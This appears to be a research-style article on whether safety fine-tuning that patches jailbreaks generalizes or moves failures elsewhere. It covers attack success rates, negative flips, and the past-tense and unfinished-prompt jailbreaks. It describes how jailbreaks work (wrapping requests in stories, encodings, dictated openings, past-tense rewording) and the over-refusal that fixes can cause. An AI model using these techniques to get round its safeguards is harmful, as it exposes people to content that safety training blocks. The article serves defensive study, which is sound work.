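# Patching jailbreaks by safety fine-tuning: whether fixes generalize or move failures elsewhere

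## Jailbreaks, safety fine-tuning and how a fix is made

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a harmful request it would refuse if someone asked plainly. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and their developers train them to refuse to help with, say, a cyberattack or a letter of false accusations. People get around that training by wrapping the request in a story, translating it, encoding it or spreading it over a long conversation. Jailbreaks that work the same way form an attack family. When a developer learns of a jailbreak, a common response is safety fine-tuning, further training to make the model handle harmful requests as the developer intends.

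Fine-tuning a model to stop a jailbreak is only partly like patching ordinary software, though developers call both a fix or a patch. A software patch usually edits a few lines, and a programmer can look up which other parts of the program use them. Fine-tuning adjusts numbers that the model uses to produce every answer, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers what else will change.

### How a model learns to refuse

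A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. These probabilities depend on billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) divides training into three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Instruction fine-tuning then trains it to do whatever users ask, and safety fine-tuning limits which requests it will carry out.

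In the simplest version, supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal or another safe reply, and adjusts the weights until the model gives those replies a high probability. Preference training uses two replies per request, one to prefer and one to avoid. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form, the developer pushes the probability of the good reply up and that of the bad reply down, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model from before the training.

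In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward replies more likely. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system that automates safety training, includes a method with a simple scoring rule. S is 1 if a reply is safe and 0 if it isn't, and C is 1 only if the model fully does what the user asked. On a harmful request the reward is S. On a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, the reward is S × C. Without C, a model could get the full reward every time by refusing everything. OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning to train its current models to reason at length before they reply, which helps them follow the company's safety policies, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

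Adjusting billions of weights takes a lot of computing resources. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. The weights are stored in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. To correct a matrix W, LoRA adds the product BA of two thin matrices and trains only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a B eight columns wide and an A eight rows high, the correction needs 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. The developer can store the correction, called an adapter, in a small file and attach or remove it later. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) swapped adapters in and out of a model without reloading the model. Even a small correction can still affect behavior beyond the jailbreaks it was trained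 to fix, because the model uses W + BA everywhere it previously used W.

The same weights serve every request. A model has no separate compartment for role-play or for chemistry that a developer could open and repair on its own. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example from a working product. After an automated attacker had found new ways to hijack the company's browser agent, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model against them and rolled it out to all users of the browser, including those who would never meet such an attack. (A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in a web page or email that an AI agent reads. It differs from a jailbreak in that the user is usually the victim.)

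A change to a model's shared weights can affect some answers more than others. Jain and colleagues trained small models on an artificial language and checked their findings on Llama models from 2023 and 2024. They found that safety fine-tuning changed the weights slightly, and that these changes acted mostly on inputs the model treated as unsafe. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a narrow fix, but it also helps explain why jailbreaks work. The jailbreak inputs produced internal activity close to that of safe inputs, so the learned change had little effect on them.

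### Why safety training leaves gaps

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) is the best-known account of why jailbreaks work, though it is based on models that companies have long since replaced. It proposed two causes.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" identifies competing objectives as one reason jailbreaks work. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets these aims against each other. For example, the prompt might tell the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it, and a refusal would then be a very unusual continuation.

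The other cause is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a text encoding or a rare language even though nobody trained it to refuse requests in that form.

To test the first idea, Wei and colleagues compared attacks with near-copies that lacked the element thought to make them work. On GPT-4, dictating an agreeable opening worked for seven of 32 harmful requests, and dictating a neutral greeting worked for two. Rules forbidding common refusal phrases worked for eight, and the reversed rules worked for none. These counts are small. On Claude v1.3, neither opening worked, though the rules against refusal phrases worked for a few requests. To test the second idea, they compared a stronger model with a weaker one, using requests written in a common encoding. GPT-4 was more vulnerable because it could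 understand more of them. It answered 11 of the 32, while GPT-3.5 Turbo answered one and mostly failed to make sense of the rest.

How well a fix works depends on what caused the jailbreak. If safety training didn't cover certain kinds of input, new training examples should help with similar inputs but may do little for others. If the model's objectives compete, adding examples doesn't remove the conflict, which Wei and colleagues attributed to the training objective itself rather than to a shortage of data.

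One of their results seems to show a patch and its limits. Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request in the role-play attacks, including attacks that worked well on GPT-4, and there was published evidence that Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play. It even refused a harmless control question under the same framings. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one other attack succeeded. Outsiders could not see how Anthropic had trained the model, so the link between the training and this pattern is only a plausible inference.

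Researchers still use the two causes, mostly as a working hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats them as the prominent explanation, notes that the reasons for particular failures remain poorly understood, and tries to refine the scheme by examining which domains of language each stage of training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) bases an experiment on mismatched generalization, hypothesizing that attack techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination because the combination lies outside the safety training.

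### From report to release

A fix starts when somebody finds an attack. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 and got it to point out software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the repair, which was ready by the end of that month. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller separate model that screens requests and replies. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Safety fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the main model itself, and developers generally use both methods.

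Many attacks come from the developer's own red team, the people or programs that attack a model to find its weaknesses. In *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI trained a model to produce prompt injections, rewarded it for each success, and used its attacks in training GPT-5.6.

A single reported attack makes a poor training set, so developers next gather or generate variants. *Rapid Response* (2024), a study of older systems, used a language model to write many variations on a few observed jailbreaks. Defenses generally improved with more variations, and a filter model fine-tuned on the variations improved the most.

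Each attack then needs a reply for the model to learn. Gupta and colleagues took these replies from the model they were repairing, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model. They drew 5,000 harmful prompts in jailbreak form from a public collection, sampled 64 answers to each, and used a vote of three judge models to classify every answer as harmful or harmless. For 2,607 prompts no answer was harmful, so no repair was needed. For five prompts every answer was harmful. The other 2,388 had both kinds of answer, and the researchers picked a harmless one at random as the training target for each prompt. The method doesn't need refusals written by an outside source, but it provides no training target for the few prompts on which the model always fails.

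Training on attacks alone is risky, since a model can learn to refuse whatever looks like an attack (over-refusal). Developers therefore mix in other material. In one version of their training data, Gupta and colleagues alternated attacks one for one with harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. ReSI divides its data among examples of the new attacks, repeats from earlier safety training, and general tasks such as mathematics problems. It uses an automated search to find the size of each share by experiment, which suggests there is little theory for choosing the right mixture.

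Developers test a model after training it, and many of the terms they use come from software. A test suite is a stored set of test cases that developers can run on every new version. A held-out test consists of cases that were not used in training, so the model cannot pass by memorizing them. An oracle is the rule or judge that decides whether an output passes. OpenAI ran fixed jailbreak tests on GPT-6 Astra, and half the prompts in each test came from a held-out attacker, meaning one that supplied no training data.

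Developers also rerun old attacks to check for regressions, which are failures that an earlier update fixed and the new one has brought back. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends turning every discovered attack into an automated test that each release must pass, and OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks from previous testing periods. ReSI replaces the current model only if a candidate is safer, still follows instructions and keeps over-refusal within a limit.

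The developer then releases the new weights, and the search for attacks begins again. Microsoft called this a "break-fix" cycle in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), which describes how it trained a family of small models. The company mixed safety data with ordinary preference data in both supervised training and DPO, gave promising versions to an independent red team, and used the team's findings to build the next round of data. After several rounds, the models gave 75% fewer harmful responses on average. Microsoft measured this on prompts from the same red team, so it is weak evidence about attacks the team had not tried.

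### Attack success rate

Researchers usually measure jailbreaks and their fixes by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer according to a specified judge. The rate depends heavily on the choice of judge and on how many attempts the attacker gets.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small models, two from 2023 and one from 2025, and scored the results in three ways. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. A judge that only checked for the absence of stock refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%). A trained classifier counted 94, and a language model that checked whether the reply gave a specific and convincing answer counted four (2.7%). On one of the models, 31 of the 50 replies chosen for scoring only translated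 the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

Judges also err on newer models. GPT-5.2 Instant scored worse than its predecessor on a set of jailbreak tests. OpenAI investigated and found that some of the errors were the judge's, while the rest looked like a real regression.

The number of attempts matters because models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed later. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Take an imaginary fix that cuts p from 5% to 1%:

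| Attempts per request | Success before the fix | Success after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 90 | 99% | 60% |

The fix removes four fifths of the successes when an attacker makes one attempt, but only about two fifths when the attacker makes 90. The formula is only a guide, because real requests differ in difficulty and real attackers adapt, but experiments show the same effect. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2, a model from 2023, 50 harmful requests without a jailbreak and sampled 100 answers to each. Their strictest judge had found no successes with one answer per request. With 100 answers, it found at least one success for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%.

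The results of Gupta and colleagues support the same conclusion. On a held-out set, attacks on their 8B model succeeded 11.5% of the time before any fix, with one answer per prompt. Training on the hardest attacks cut this to 2.1%, or to 5.1% with the harmless prompts mixed in. But in the earlier step, with 64 answers per prompt, the unrepaired model had given at least one harmful answer to 48% of the attacks. The comparison between 11.5% and 48% is rough because the prompts and sampling settings differ, but the gap is large for the same model and panel of judges.

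Developers count failures in different ways. In OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak tests of Astra, the attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it resists all of them. For GPT‑Red, the company averaged over single attempts and reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of direct prompt injections. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, a 0.05% failure rate would give an attacker with a thousand tries a 39% chance of at least one success.

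## What it means for a fix to move a failure

People often describe jailbreak repair as whack-a-mole. Willison (2026), a programmer, quoted on his blog a prediction that defense against prompt injection will remain a "perpetual whack-a-mole game". The phrase can mean any of three claims. The weak claim is that a fix leaves other failures in place. The middle claim is that a fix itself causes some new failures. The strong claim is that fixes only exchange one failure for another and never reduce the total.

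If only the weak claim is true, each fix helps and developers should make more of them, but fixing is wasted effort if the strong claim is true.

### The three claims

The weak claim assumes that the model has more than one vulnerability and that the fix doesn't remove them all. A single attack that still works after the fix confirms it. Refuting it would take proof that no attack works, which testing can't provide because nobody can try every input. The December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provides strong evidence for the weak claim. The institute's testers found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system they had tested. This finding doesn't show whether any fix created those vulnerabilities.

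The middle claim, that the fix causes some new failures, is true only if the model handled some input correctly before the fix and now gets it wrong because of the fix. A new failure can be a harmful answer or a needless refusal. One well-documented case is enough to confirm the claim. A developer can refute it only for a stated set of inputs, by showing that new failures there are no more common than they would have been without the fix.

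The strong claim is that no training can lower the total of all failures, which assumes there is some way to add them up. A single fix that lowered the total would refute it. But a defender can always suppose that the missing failures went somewhere nobody looked, and with that allowance no test could refute the claim. To make it testable, researchers have to choose the inputs in advance and decide how much each kind of failure counts, because a needless refusal usually does less harm than instructions for a weapon.

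AISI also has some evidence against the strong claim. Its testers looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. Breaking the earlier system took ten minutes of expert effort and a publicly known attack, while breaking the later one took more than seven hours and a new attack. Both attacks worked about equally well once found, so the later system was still vulnerable, but jailbreaking it took roughly forty times as long. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of one fix, because developers had also added other safeguards, such as real-time monitoring. AISI also saw much less progress outside biological misuse.

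### Regressions, late discoveries and changes of judge

If somebody reports a new attack a week after a fix, the quickest way to check whether the fix moved the failure is to run the attack on the old model, if the developer has kept a copy. If the old model fails too, the vulnerability existed before the fix and was discovered later, which supports only the weak claim. Such discoveries may well cluster after a fix, because attackers who lose one method have a reason to look for another.

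If a model passes a test case before an update and fails it afterward, the case is a negative flip, whatever the cause. It is a regression only if the update caused the change. A regression can be the loss of any behavior that was right before the update, not only of an earlier fix.

A negative flip can also come from the judge. If the developer changed judges between the two tests, they can rescore the saved replies from both versions with the same judge. This helps, but some flips may still be judging errors, because fine-tuning changes how a model writes and a judge may make more mistakes on the new style. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with human labels, using 6,642 replies. The judges' accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic, and was often close to chance. These replies were hard to judge because another automatic judge had already flagged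 every one as harmful, but attack success rates are calculated by counting flagged replies.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes apparent losses in automated safety scores when Google trained a model to refuse fewer harmless requests. Staff read the flagged replies and found that the losses were overwhelmingly either scoring errors or real failures that the company did not consider egregious. Reading only the cases whose verdict changed takes less work than rereading a whole test, and it is probably the best single check on an automated judge.

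### A fix that helps overall and hurts in one place

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 harmful prompts, trains a fix, and runs the same prompts again. Failures fall from 120 to 50 because the fix stopped 90 attacks, but 20 other prompts began to fail. The total would also be 50 if the fix had stopped 70 attacks and changed nothing else.

| | Pass after | Fail after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
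| Passed before | 860 | 20 | 880 |
| Failed before | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Now suppose all 20 new failures belong to one attack family, such as role-play framings, which has 50 prompts in the test. Five of those prompts failed before the fix and still fail after it. The family's failure rate has risen from 10% to 50%, while the rate for the other 950 prompts has fallen from about 12% to under 3%. The middle claim looks true here, and the strong claim is false for these 1,000 prompts.

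Whether the fix made the model safer depends on what attackers send. The role-play family makes up 5% of the test, but an attacker who knows about the weakness can send only role-play attacks. If the family made up more than about 19% of real attacks, and the failure rates within each group matched those in the test, the fix would raise the overall failure rate.

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repairing a jailbreak damages a model's responses to similar prompts. For each jailbreak that had worked on a model, the researchers generated 19 reworded harmful versions and ten harmless prompts that shared its structure or alarming words. They scored the repaired model separately on the harmful and harmless prompts. In some cases, the model wrongly refused many of the harmless prompts even though its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, barely changed.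 This is good evidence that an average score can hide damage on prompts similar to the jailbreak. However, the repairs used activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it runs but not its weights, so the experiment doesn't show how often fine-tuning causes such damage.

### McNemar's test

Because the same prompts appear in both runs of the imaginary test, the developer can compare them pair by pair. McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the prompts whose result changed. If the update made no difference overall, a changed prompt would be as likely to be a new failure as a fixed one, like a coin landing heads or tails. With b new failures and c fixed ones, the usual statistic is

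(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

For the whole test, b is 20 and c is 90, which gives 69² / 110, or about 43.3. If new failures and fixes were equally likely, a value that large would occur less than once in a billion tests, so chance does not explain the improvement.

When few results have changed, the formula is inaccurate, so researchers calculate the coin-flip probability directly. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which uses the test to compare detectors of AI-written text, switches to this exact version below 25 changed pairs. The role-play family has 20 new failures and no fixes. The chance of 20 coin flips all landing the same way is 2 × (1/2)^20, or about one in 500,000. The same test therefore shows a clear improvement overall and a clear deterioration in the role-play family.

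If the developer noticed the family only after looking through many, the result is weaker evidence, because something odd is more likely to turn up by chance in at least one of 40 families. A simple and rather strict correction is to multiply the probability by 40, which here gives about one in 13,000.

McNemar's test also can't detect an even exchange of old failures for new ones, because it only compares the number of fixes with the number of new failures. If the fix had stopped 60 attacks and let 60 others succeed, the test would have found no difference, even if every one of those changes was real. The strong whack-a-mole claim describes this kind of exchange, so a developer who wants to detect it has to look at the new failures themselves.

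### Measuring negative flips

The idea of counting such cases comes from work on ordinary accuracy. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, a study of image classifiers, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) defined the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of test cases. In the imaginary test, the rate is 20 / 1,000, or 2%.

Other researchers divide by something else, so rates from different papers may not be comparable. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, count only cases that the old model got right, which would give 20 / 880, or about 2.3%. Yan and colleagues also proposed a relative rate, because a model that makes few errors can't have many negative flips. They divide the negative flip rate by

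(1 − old error rate) × new error rate

If the two models' errors were independent, the expected rate in the example would be 0.88 × 0.05, or 4.4%, so the relative rate is about 45%. For the role-play family alone, it is 89%, which means that knowing which role-play prompts the old model failed on would tell you little about which ones the new model fails on.

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Apple, applied the measure to language model updates. The models are now old, but one result shows how many answers can change while the overall score barely moves. After an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, went from 72.74% to 72.91%. Yet 10.27% of the questions were negative flips, which went from right to wrong, and these were offset by slightly more that went from wrong to right.

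They added two measures. One also counts cases where both versions are wrong but in different ways. The other is for tasks such as summarizing, where answers are scored by degree rather than as right or wrong, and gives the share of cases whose score fell and the average size of the fall. A graded measure could be useful for jailbreaks too, because a pass-or-fail judge would record the same failure for a vague harmful answer and a detailed one, even though a model that moves from the first to the second has become worse.

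Both groups also found ways to reduce negative flips. Yan and colleagues penalized the new model during training for departing from the old one, with extra weight on examples the old model had got right. When they trained the same network twice, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate stayed near 30%. Echterhoff and colleagues trained an adapter that learned partly from the old version. It cut negative flips in the Llama case by about 40% and raised accuracy to 79.53%. In these tasks, a developer could reduce new errors without giving up the update's gains. Neither group tested jailbreaks, but *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) comes closer by extending the idea to "robustness negative flips", where an update makes a model vulnerable to an attack on an input that used to be secure.

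Sheng and Lu tried to predict which cases would break in five updates of small open models, using signals such as the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's. No signal worked best across all tasks and updates, so for now developers mostly have to find the broken cases by testing the updated model.

### New failures that are only chance

Even with the same judge and the same prompts, some negative flips are due to chance. If a prompt gets a harmful answer 10% of the time, the chance that it passes one test and fails the next is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. The chance of the reverse, which looks like a fix, is also 9%. In a test with 200 such prompts, an update that changes nothing will produce about 18 apparent new failures and 18 apparent fixes. The total number of failures hardly changes, so noise alone can make it look as if the update moved failures from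 some prompts to others.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this kind of noise on four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered 876 harmful requests 20 times each, using five random seeds (starting numbers for a program's random choices) at each of four temperatures, which set how random the choice of words is. A judge labeled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got more than one label across their 20 answers, although the model's weights stayed the same. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, 5% to 12% of prompts still changed label, probably because of rounding differences in the hardware and noise in the judge. At temperature 1, the figure was 13% to 24%.

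Some topics had more unstable prompts than others. In one model examined more closely, 89% of the requests about copyrighted text were highly unstable, while none of the requests about self-harm were. A fix can therefore seem to have moved failures to a group of borderline requests only because the results for that group are always changing.

The remedy is to run each prompt several times on both versions and compare failure rates. If the developer uses ten runs per version and counts a prompt as failing when at least five answers are harmful, the prompt with the 10% failure rate will look like a new failure about once in 600 comparisons, instead of once in 11. But this rule would also usually miss a rise from 10% to 40%, which a persistent attacker would notice, so it is better to compare the rates directly.

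In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) sampled ten answers to each of a set of ordinary exam questions from each version of a model. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, 306 of 2,000 questions reliably improved and 254 reliably got worse, while the overall score rose by only 2.8 points. For a Llama update, Cacioli compared repeated sampling with a single answer per question at temperature 0. The single answers missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes, and 83 of the 329 changes they did show were not reliable.

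These counts probably overstate the problem. Cacioli's method treats a shift of two answers in ten as reliable. For a question that a model gets right half the time, chance alone produces a shift that large about half the time. But most of the shifts were much bigger, so the basic finding of large movements in both directions still holds.

In the imaginary test, 20 new failures scattered over 1,000 prompts could be due to chance, but 20 in one family of 50 prompts would be very unlikely. If each prompt in that family had a 10% chance of failing both before and after the fine-tuning, the developer should expect four or five new failures and about as many prompts that failed before and now pass.

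### Why a fix needs a control

Repeated sampling deals with randomness in the answers, but training is random too, and a developer who trains only one repaired model can't see how much that matters. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small models from 2024, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two sets of ordinary questions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca. Each set had 14,624 examples and no questions about safety. They repeated every training run with five random seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They tested the resulting 150 models, which included some from a follow-up experiment, on 440 harmful requests and recorded the share that each model carried out.

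In the most extreme case, Llama fine-tuned on Dolly for four passes carried out 73% of the requests with one random seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of that gap reflects randomness in the answers. When the researchers tested the same model five times, its score also varied, generally by more after fine-tuning than before. These were small models that carried out most harmful requests, so the spread could be quite different for a large, well-defended model, but we can't assume it is zero. Yan and colleagues had found something similar in image classifiers. Two copies of a network that differed only in their random starting weights had the same accuracy, 78.3%, but disagreed on 10.4% of the images.

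Fraser and colleagues also found that the harmless training made every one of these model and dataset combinations substantially less safe. This makes it hard to blame a new failure on a fix. Training on everyday questions can break a refusal, so the attack examples in the fix may not have caused the failure.

To separate the two, the developer needs a control model, a copy of the original that gets the same amount of training with the same settings but on harmless data. If the control has four new failures in the role-play family, where the patched model had 20, the attack examples probably account for about 16. If the control also has 20, almost any further training would have caused them. Either case is a regression for users, but the developer should change the examples in the first case and the training method in the second. The developer also needs to train both models with several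 seeds to tell a real difference from the kind of spread that Fraser and colleagues saw.

Training on harmless prompts alone, as a control, can raise or lower attack success. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, it raised attack success from 1.1% to 6.8% on one test of their 8B model and lowered it from 20.1% to 11.8% on a different test of their 3B model.

The choice of harmless data also matters. In a follow-up experiment, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones Llama had written. Training Llama on its own answers did far less damage than training it on the original ones, and with Dolly it made the model slightly safer after one pass. The researchers concluded that most of the damage came from the unfamiliar material rather than from the fine-tuning process itself. A control should therefore resemble the fix in everything except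 the attacks. If the fix uses the model's own answers, as Gupta and colleagues' did, the control should too. Otherwise, training on unfamiliar answers could damage the control model so much that the fix would look harmless by comparison.

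## Whether a fix covers other wordings of the same request

People can word the same request in many ways, and a training set contains only a few of them. A model has paraphrase robustness if it makes the same decision however someone words the request. Without this robustness, a fix stops the attacks in the training examples, but an attacker can get around the fix by rephrasing them.

A fix can work on new requests phrased like those in the fine-tuning data and still fail when the fine-tuning requests are reworded. Tests therefore have to vary the wording as well as the request, but the best-known experiment on such fixes varied only the request.

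### The past-tense jailbreak

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, showed that slight rewording could get past the safety training of the time. Companies have since replaced the models tested in the paper, so its results describe older models. The researchers took 100 harmful requests covering ten kinds of harm and had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each one 20 times as a question about the past. They counted the attack on a request as a success if at least one of the 20 replies was harmful. Three judges scored the replies separately: GPT-4, Llama-3 70B and a rule-based program.

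GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests and 88% of the past-tense ones, according to the GPT-4 judge. The other two judges put the past-tense figure at 65% and 73%. Part of the increase comes from having 20 tries, but a single rewording was enough for 57% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0% to 53%, and Llama-3 8B, which had a system prompt urging caution, went from 0% to 27%. R2D2 had the highest rate, at 98%. Its developers had trained it against a different attack, which appends strings found by automated search, but it already answered 23% of the direct requests.

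Rewriting the requests in the future tense also worked, but less well, succeeding on 61% of requests to GPT-4o and only 5% of those to Claude. The past tense therefore mattered, but it doesn't fully explain why the rewrites worked. Rewriting also turned commands into general questions, which may differ slightly in meaning, although the judges compared each reply with the original request.

### Repairing the past-tense failure

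Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to fix GPT-3.5 Turbo, on which the attack had succeeded 74% of the time. They produced 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, paired each with the same short refusal, and fine-tuned the model on them. They kept the other 50 requests for testing. To limit over-refusal, they mixed in ordinary conversations from a public dataset in four proportions.

| Refusals as a share of training data | Attack success, GPT-4 judge | Attack success, Llama-3 70B judge | Over-refusal |
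|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 74% | 47% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 0% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 61% |

Over-refusal here is the share of 100 harmless requests that the model refused. These requests covered the same topics as the harmful ones. With only 50 test requests, the difference between 0% and 2% is a single request, which is too small to be meaningful. The attack almost never succeeded once refusals made up 5% of the data, but over-refusal kept rising.

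Every version contained 394 refusals, so the researchers changed the percentage by varying the number of ordinary conversations, from about 19,300 in the 2% mixture to about 900 in the 30% mixture. The low over-refusal at 2% might therefore come from the smaller share of refusals or from much more training on ordinary conversations.

The test requests were new, so the model can't have memorized which ones to refuse. It had learned something that applied to past-tense requests in general. But the researchers tested the repaired models only on direct, past-tense and harmless requests, not on other jailbreaks. Future-tense wordings had succeeded 25% of the time on the original GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the researchers report no such figure for the repaired versions. If the training had taught the model to refuse harmful requests whatever their grammar, that figure should have fallen too. They also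 don't report how the repaired models handled harmless questions about the past, so a model that had started refusing such questions could have passed their tests.

*ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) repeated the 5% and 30% mixtures on four open models from 2024. It measured over-refusal on a harder set of harmless prompts, so its over-refusal figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

| Model | Attack success: no fix | 5% refusals | 30% refusals | Over-refusal: no fix | 5% refusals | 30% refusals |
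|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 21% | 3% | 28.9% | 50.8% | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 47% | 0% | 12.9% | 38.8% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% | 0% | 0% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 94.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28% | 21% | 8% | 43.5% | 57.9% | 91.8% |

The 5% mixture, which had eliminated the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, made almost no difference to Qwen. The 30% mixture worked on all four models, but the fine-tuned Qwen also refused nearly every harmless prompt in the test. Its 0% attack success is very weak evidence that it can recognize a harmful request in the past tense, because a model that refuses everything would get the same score.

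Park and colleagues also tested whether a fix for past-tense jailbreaks helps against other attacks. Their own method finds the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) involved in the jailbreak, then temporarily rescales the output of those heads while fine-tuning the model to refuse. On Llama, this cut the past-tense attack's success rate from 42% to 8%. The success rates of two other attacks fell from 15% to 1% and from 30% to 15%.

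This is some evidence that a fix for one wording can carry over to others. However, the repaired model refused 66.8% of the harmless prompts, up from 28.9%, so the fix may have worked partly by making the model more likely to refuse anything that looked suspicious.

### Training on unfinished sentences

In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) directly tested whether a fix for some wordings covers others. In their jailbreak, the user leaves a harmful question unfinished, often adding the opening words of an answer, so a refusal would be an awkward way to continue the sentence. The researchers compared nine kinds of opening, such as phrases that introduce a method, an example or a numbered step.

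Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful replies to 32.9% of complete questions and 57.9% of unfinished ones. This measure was lenient, since an automated judge scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 and any score above 0 counted as harmful. Human graders also found a gap, though, with 24.8% for complete questions and 47.1% for one kind of unfinished question. Adding the markers that normally show a chat model where the user's message begins and ends nearly closed Llama's gap, to 16.7% against 18.2%, but widened the gap on Qwen3-4B.

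The fix was a LoRA adapter for Llama, trained on 1,000 unfinished harmful prompts, each followed by an immediate refusal. Each prompt ended with a bare comma, a phrase introducing an example, or a phrase introducing a method. The harmful requests came from a different dataset than the test questions. After training, harmful replies to prompts with the method phrase fell substantially. Results for the other two endings stayed close to their earlier levels, so the fix didn't cover even all the types of prompt it was trained on.

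The fix did little for wordings outside the training set. Training had left out seven of the nine kinds of opening, and the model clearly improved on only one of them, the numbered step. Kim and colleagues write in the main text that most of the unseen kinds became more vulnerable, with more harmful replies and later refusals, but in a figure caption they call the changes marginal and write that several kinds got worse on both measures.

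If the declines are real, they support the middle whack-a-mole claim, that a fix itself causes some new failures. But the researchers describe no control model and no repeated training runs, so the cause is uncertain. They also found that the tuned model improved more on complete questions than on unfinished ones, even though it was trained only on unfinished ones. They suggest that refusing abruptly conflicts with the model's much earlier training to continue a sentence coherently, an example of the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described.

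The same training made Qwen3-4B refuse sooner, but the quality of its text declined and attack success rose. Kim and colleagues attribute both problems to a mismatch in style between the training, which forced outright refusals, and Qwen's tendency to reinterpret a harmful request as something safe. This explanation is more believable because Fraser and colleagues found that training a model on unfamiliar answers made it less safe, even when the questions were harmless. A developer could test the explanation by repeating the fix with safe replies that Qwen wrote itself.

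### Learning the wording instead of the harm

Training on one phrase can fail to cover another that does the same job. Kim and colleagues attribute this to shortcut learning, in which a model picks up a feature that predicts the right answer in its training data but has little to do with why the answer is right. Fine-tuning strengthens whatever makes the refusals in the data more probable. If a phrase comes before a refusal in hundreds of examples and is rare elsewhere, linking refusal to the phrase reduces training error about as much as linking it to the harm. A phrase that introduces a method is fairly distinctive, but commas and "for example" are common in harmless text, so they make poor signals, and the fix barely worked on them.

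If this explanation is right, the tuned model would also refuse harmless unfinished sentences that end with the method phrase. Kim and colleagues don't report testing this, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

The past-tense experiment provides a little more support. The attack worked on nearly every request about hacking or fraud, but less often on requests for harassment or sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that harassment and sexual requests contain conspicuous words that often trigger a refusal in any tense. If so, the models' original safety training had partly taught them to refuse based on particular words.

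### What the weight change responds to

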